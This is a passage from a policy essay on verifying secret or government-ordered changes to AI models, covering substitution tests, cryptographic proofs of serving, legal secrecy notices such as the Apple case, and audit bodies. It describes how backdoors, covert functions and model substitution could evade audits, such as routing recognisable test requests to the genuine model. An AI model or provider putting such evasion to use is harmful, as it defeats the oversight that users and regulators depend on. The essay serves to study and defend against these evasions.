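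*API-TAIL* (2026) is a test that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the declared model. A provider can legitimately change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, but this shifts all the answers together, and the test estimates and corrects for that shift. If a substitute model writes only some of the answers, an excess of very unlikely answers remains after the correction.

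The researchers tried the test on 26 honest services that ran two open models, and it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time on any of them. They also tried it on providers that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. Using 200 requests, it detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. At a 6.9 per cent false-alarm rate, 20 tests of an honest service could easily produce an alarm, so a verifier who gets one should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

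The test is less suited to detecting a covert function. M₁ and a secretly altered copy of it would probably differ much less than two separate models do. The altered copy might also serve very few people. If it handled one request in 1,000, a verifier who sent 200 requests would get no answer from it about 82 per cent of the time. API-TAIL is also designed to tolerate a provider's default system prompt, so a pass doesn't rule out a hidden instruction.

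*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can detect specially constructed test requests and send them to the genuine model. The verifier should therefore use requests that look like ordinary traffic and send them from many accounts.

Checking answers that real users have already received would be better still. The developer could attach a signed receipt to each answer, with a commitment to the request, the answer and the random numbers. The verifier would later choose some receipts at random and ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced each answer. The developer couldn't treat the checked answers differently, because it wouldn't know when producing them which ones the verifier would choose. If 300 proofs all succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the answers came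 from another source.

In the figures collected by Xia and colleagues, proving one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours on one GPU. Xia and colleagues also list a much faster system from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, a developer could prove many answers as it produced them. Attested servers would be even faster, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware. With either method, the commitment should cover the system prompt and the filter as well as the weights.

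Linking the declared training run to the model in use matters because small training runs are easy to hide. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to detect undeclared training, such as measuring a data centre's power use, but their concern is runs that use thousands of chips for months. An extra 20-minute fine-tuning run would not stand out. A verifier who can show that the public gets the model from the declared run doesn't need to find every other run.

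### When the declared recipe is the problem

Even if the developer proves every link in the chain, it will have shown only that it trained M₁ exactly as declared. If the government's 500 examples protect the ruling party's donors more than the opposition's, M₁ can still learn to do the same.

Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that a model was produced as claimed from verifying that it has the required properties. Aguirre and Millet write that AICert could let a verifier attest that fine-tuning did not introduce any backdoors, but they acknowledge that the project has yet to address detecting poisoned models and datasets. A hash identifies a dataset, and proof of the training run shows which examples shaped the model, but someone still has to decide whether those examples are harmless.

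## Who may check, and what secrecy allows

Somebody has to appoint the verifier and decide what it may examine and publish. The government that orders a change often has a say in these decisions. In some countries it can also forbid the developer to mention the order.

### Technical capability notices

In the United Kingdom, the Home Secretary can secretly order a communications company to stay able to hand over data when the authorities have a warrant. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this order a technical capability notice. It can require a company to remove encryption that the company applied, and it can apply to companies outside the country. The authorities still need a separate warrant or data request to read a particular person's data.

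The Home Secretary must consult the company before giving a notice and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, then reviews the Home Secretary's conclusion that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A company that objects can refer the notice back, and a Technical Advisory Board then considers the technical requirements and the cost. The company need not comply during this review, but it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds new requirements.

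All these people examine the order and the reasons for it. Part 9 of the Act, which governs notices, does not task any of them with testing whether the altered product does only what the notice required. Under another part, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must keep the operation of notices under review, so an official inspection is possible, but the company's users would probably never hear of it. The company and its staff may not disclose a notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. The Home Secretary may also develop or supply systems that help companies comply, so a company could run a government-made component that it is not allowed to mention.

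### The notice to Apple

Apple's iCloud stores users' files and backups. Under an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, the encryption keys exist only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even when the law requires Apple to hand it over.

The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, and the Washington Post revealed it the next month. Apple withdrew the feature in the UK within weeks and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal named the parties and disclosed what the case was about.

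American officials objected that the notice threatened their citizens' privacy, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances".

Apple began a second claim in July 2026. It became public in August, when the tribunal notified two campaign groups that had brought their own case, according to one of them (Liberty, 2026). At a hearing in September, the Home Secretary argued that merely confirming the notice would damage national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) describes how little evidence she offered. Her witness said that the government had investigated the press leaks and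 identified no official source, but gave no details. She also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, because the parties agreed that the planned December 2026 date was impractical.

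The tribunal's procedure suggests one way for a verifier to work with secret material. The judges heard part of the September argument in public, part without the campaigners, and part without the campaigners or Apple. Whenever they excluded a party, a barrister instructed by the tribunal argued for that party's interests. A verifier could see a secret order on similar terms without working for the government that wrote it. It might not be able to tell the public much, though. On the same day, the tribunal issued two further judgments that the public can't read.

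### Checking a change that nobody may mention

Outsiders could see that Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection in Britain, but not how the withdrawal related to the government's secret notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. Computer Weekly reported that Apple withdrew it rather than comply. Only the text of the notice could settle which account is right, or whether the notice required anything else. After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. The government has therefore declared what the notice requires, but outsiders cannot check whether it requires anything more.

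The courts can get round some of this secrecy by working from assumed facts. In July 2025 the tribunal told the government to agree such facts with Apple, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The judges could then hear legal arguments in public about an order whose existence was only assumed. A verifier can't do the same, because it has to compare a real product with a real order.

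Suppose the government had issued the order about home addresses in secret. A verifier who had saved answers from the original model could still discover that the changed model refuses address requests. But the verifier would have no declared effect to test, no pass mark, and no declared examples from which to train a reference model. The developer could not legally explain an odd result, so it would have to stay silent whether the result came from the order, an accident, or a covert function the developer had added itself.

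The government also chooses who learns more. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but not discuss the matter in detail with Congress. In February 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office need not say whether it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

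A government with good reason to keep an order secret could still make a later check possible by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the order's text on the day it issues the order. A verifier with security clearance could compare the changed model with the text, and once the secrecy ended, anyone could confirm that nobody had rewritten the order in the meantime. To hide even the existence of an order, the government could publish one commitment every week, most of them to blank pages.

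### Whether a notice could reach an AI service

The Act does not mention AI, but its definitions cover anyone who offers people in the UK a service that helps them create, manage or store communications sent over a network, including communications between a person and a thing. A chatbot that receives and stores messages sent over the internet seems to be such a service. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that Home Office guidance interprets "telecommunications operator" to include the operator of any website.

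The limits on what a notice can require are tighter. A notice must help the authorities use warrants or data requests, and it can impose only the kinds of obligation that ministers have listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, which include to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" systems. A notice might therefore make a developer keep conversations in readable form, or build a component that copies a suspect's chats to the police. It probably couldn't make a model refuse to give out addresses, because a refusal doesn't help anyone carry out a warrant.

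The Act also provides for national security notices, which come closer to covering a model's behaviour. They can require an operator in the UK to take any steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security. However, they cannot require steps whose main purpose is to do something that needs a warrant. The same ban on disclosure applies.

No known case has applied either kind of notice to an AI service, so the question is untested. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because recipients are not allowed to discuss the notices.

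### The Huawei centre

The five outside experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher in 1993 had a few weeks. Britain has tried a standing body, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone networks.

Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the centre's programme of work. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board, established in 2014, supervised the centre. In 2019 the NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

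The reviewers had far more access than outside testers of AI models usually get. They could read source code, request hardware and test the equipment on replicas of real networks. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger installations, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). They normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected networks and Huawei at the same time. They could delay giving Huawei the details of a flaw that mattered to the whole country, and they did so in 2019. The oversight board published its conclusions every year, and its reports for 2019 and 2020 had no confidential annex.

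They found serious flaws, including critical ones in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major one in the process, the kind of side effect a verifier of a mandated change would look for. Careless engineering can be hard to tell from sabotage without evidence about intentions, but the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

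The reviewers also struggled to confirm that the equipment ran the code they had read. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. If the same source always produces the same binary, a reviewer can compile the code and compare the result with the installed file. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* recounts that earlier reports had warned that Huawei could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary". A reviewer who got a different file could not tell whether somebody had hidden something or the build process was just inconsistent.

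By the end of 2019, after nine years, the centre had matched source code to binary for eight product builds. The board called this a "bespoke project" and doubted it would last, because Huawei's ordinary build process did not produce matching files. Huawei promised matches for all official releases to British networks from December 2020. Britain's four network operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

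An AI developer faces the same problem when its training runs don't repeat exactly, or when it serves different versions to different customers. Here too, the developer has to make the process repeatable before anyone asks for a review, because rebuilding it afterwards is slow and must be done again for each version.

The board's next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), shows how a company can limit a reviewer without openly refusing anything. The board complained that a contractual matter had restricted the NCSC's choice of products to examine. Huawei also delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late and let the letter delegating authority to the centre's director lapse for a time. The board concluded that the late deliveries did no harm and that the centre remained independent.

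A centre like the one Britain used for Huawei would work best for checking a mandated change if the developer were the only suspect. The British government could trust the Huawei centre because the government vetted the staff and approved the programme. If the same government had ordered the change, it would also be a suspect, and those arrangements would give it control over the reviewers.

### What the encryption dispute implies for models

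People have argued since the Clipper chip about whether a government can safely require access to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen computer security specialists including Matt Blaze and Ron Rivest, argues that nobody knows how to make such access safe. Designers would have to give up good practices, such as deleting keys immediately after use. The added complexity would introduce flaws, and whoever stored the keys would attract spies and criminals. If one government obtained access, others would demand it too.

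The argument about theft applies to a hidden phrase that unlocks addresses for the police, but not to an order to refuse address requests, which creates no key. Such a phrase may be easier to steal than a well-guarded key because it passes through the developer's servers every time someone uses it. Changing it could also mean retraining the model. The argument about complexity applies to any change in the weights, since fine-tuning on one subject can alter behaviour on others. The warning about other governments applies to orders to refuse requests as much as to orders to provide access.

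The British government answers that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. Its spokesperson also told Martin that strict safeguards apply, that the government never has direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and judges should make these decisions, not technology companies. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, two senior GCHQ specialists argued in 2018 that if agencies have to hack devices instead, they need security flaws that the public would want them to disclose.

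Judicial approval is a serious answer to the question of who should decide, because a judge can weigh whether protecting people's addresses justifies restricting a chatbot. But the judge approves the order before training and can't know what else the training will change. Changing a model also removes a safeguard that exists under a technical capability notice, where the police still need separate legal authority to obtain someone's data. A change to a model's weights affects every user from the day of release, without any further decision.

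A third group designs systems meant to expose abuse. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk designed a version of Apple's photo scanning in which Apple can decrypt nothing until a judge approves. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed a way for outside groups to certify a secret blocklist. These designs account for individual items, such as a decryption or an entry on a list, so they suit filters well. The nearest equivalent for a change to the weights is a verifiable record of the training run. The record would show what the developer did but not everything the model learned, and a government with secrecy powers might forbid the developer from publishing it.

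### Who could audit an AI model

No tester is independent in every case, so the choice depends on who ordered the change.

| Tester | Answers to | Least independent when |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies such as CAISI | The US executive | The executive asked for the change |
| European Commission | The EU's institutions | The change implements an EU rule |
| Proposed evaluator under Congress | The US Congress | Congress required the change by law |
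| Outside researchers | Their funders | The developer decides what they may see |

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the US executive branch has a conflict of interest. It says that every institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models belongs to that branch. The same branch awards contracts, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company that depends on the executive branch's decisions may adopt an official's preferences without being ordered to. The access that officials need to test a model also gives them a chance to shape it.

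CAISI's review of the Fable 5 safeguards is open to this objection. Memorandum M-26-04 doesn't remove the conflict, because its disclosures go only to the agency buying the model.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator that does not answer to the president, either within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, or as a new body. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. Until then, the think tank wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models, so that a later decision to shut the researchers out would attract attention.

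It also expects developers to welcome these audits, because a developer under pressure could truthfully reply that nobody could insert a backdoor undetected. That reply is too strong, because present audits miss many planted behaviours, and queries alone can't rule out a backdoor that checks a digital signature. But developers could still say that a backdoor might well be discovered, which could deter some officials.

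Banerjee and Aarne, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mostly treat the US government as a defender. They recommend four measures:

- Exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of developers' infrastructure, while private security companies try to poison their models
- Voluntary security standards from NIST
- A centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats
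- Research programmes on detecting sabotaged models, securing infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised

The exercises could show how well audits work against professional attackers, which auditors badly need to know. But if the US government ordered the change, the information-sharing centre would show that government, itself a suspect, how the developers defend themselves. The two proposals therefore address different threats, and a country could adopt both.

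The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts and demand technical access to a model, including source code. These powers could make the Commission a useful check on a change that the US or Chinese government had ordered.

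These powers have limits. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, but a slight preference for one party's donors might be neither a breach of the Act nor a systemic risk. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so a secret order from a European government could well fall outside the Commission's powers. When a developer adds a watermark to comply with an EU code of practice, the Commission would be checking the effects of the EU's own requirement.

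### When a court treats the developer as the risk

A verifier who distrusts the government needs the developer's help, and a US court ruling may have made it riskier for developers to resist a government. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

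The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

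The technical concern is reasonable, whatever the Pentagon's motives. A supplier that can alter a model after delivery could add a covert function, and a customer who sees only the answers might not notice. The Pentagon could detect a substitution without excluding the supplier, by using a commitment to the delivered weights together with attested servers. If the Pentagon instead took control of the weights and retrained the model, its own changes would need checking, and Anthropic might no longer have the records to help.
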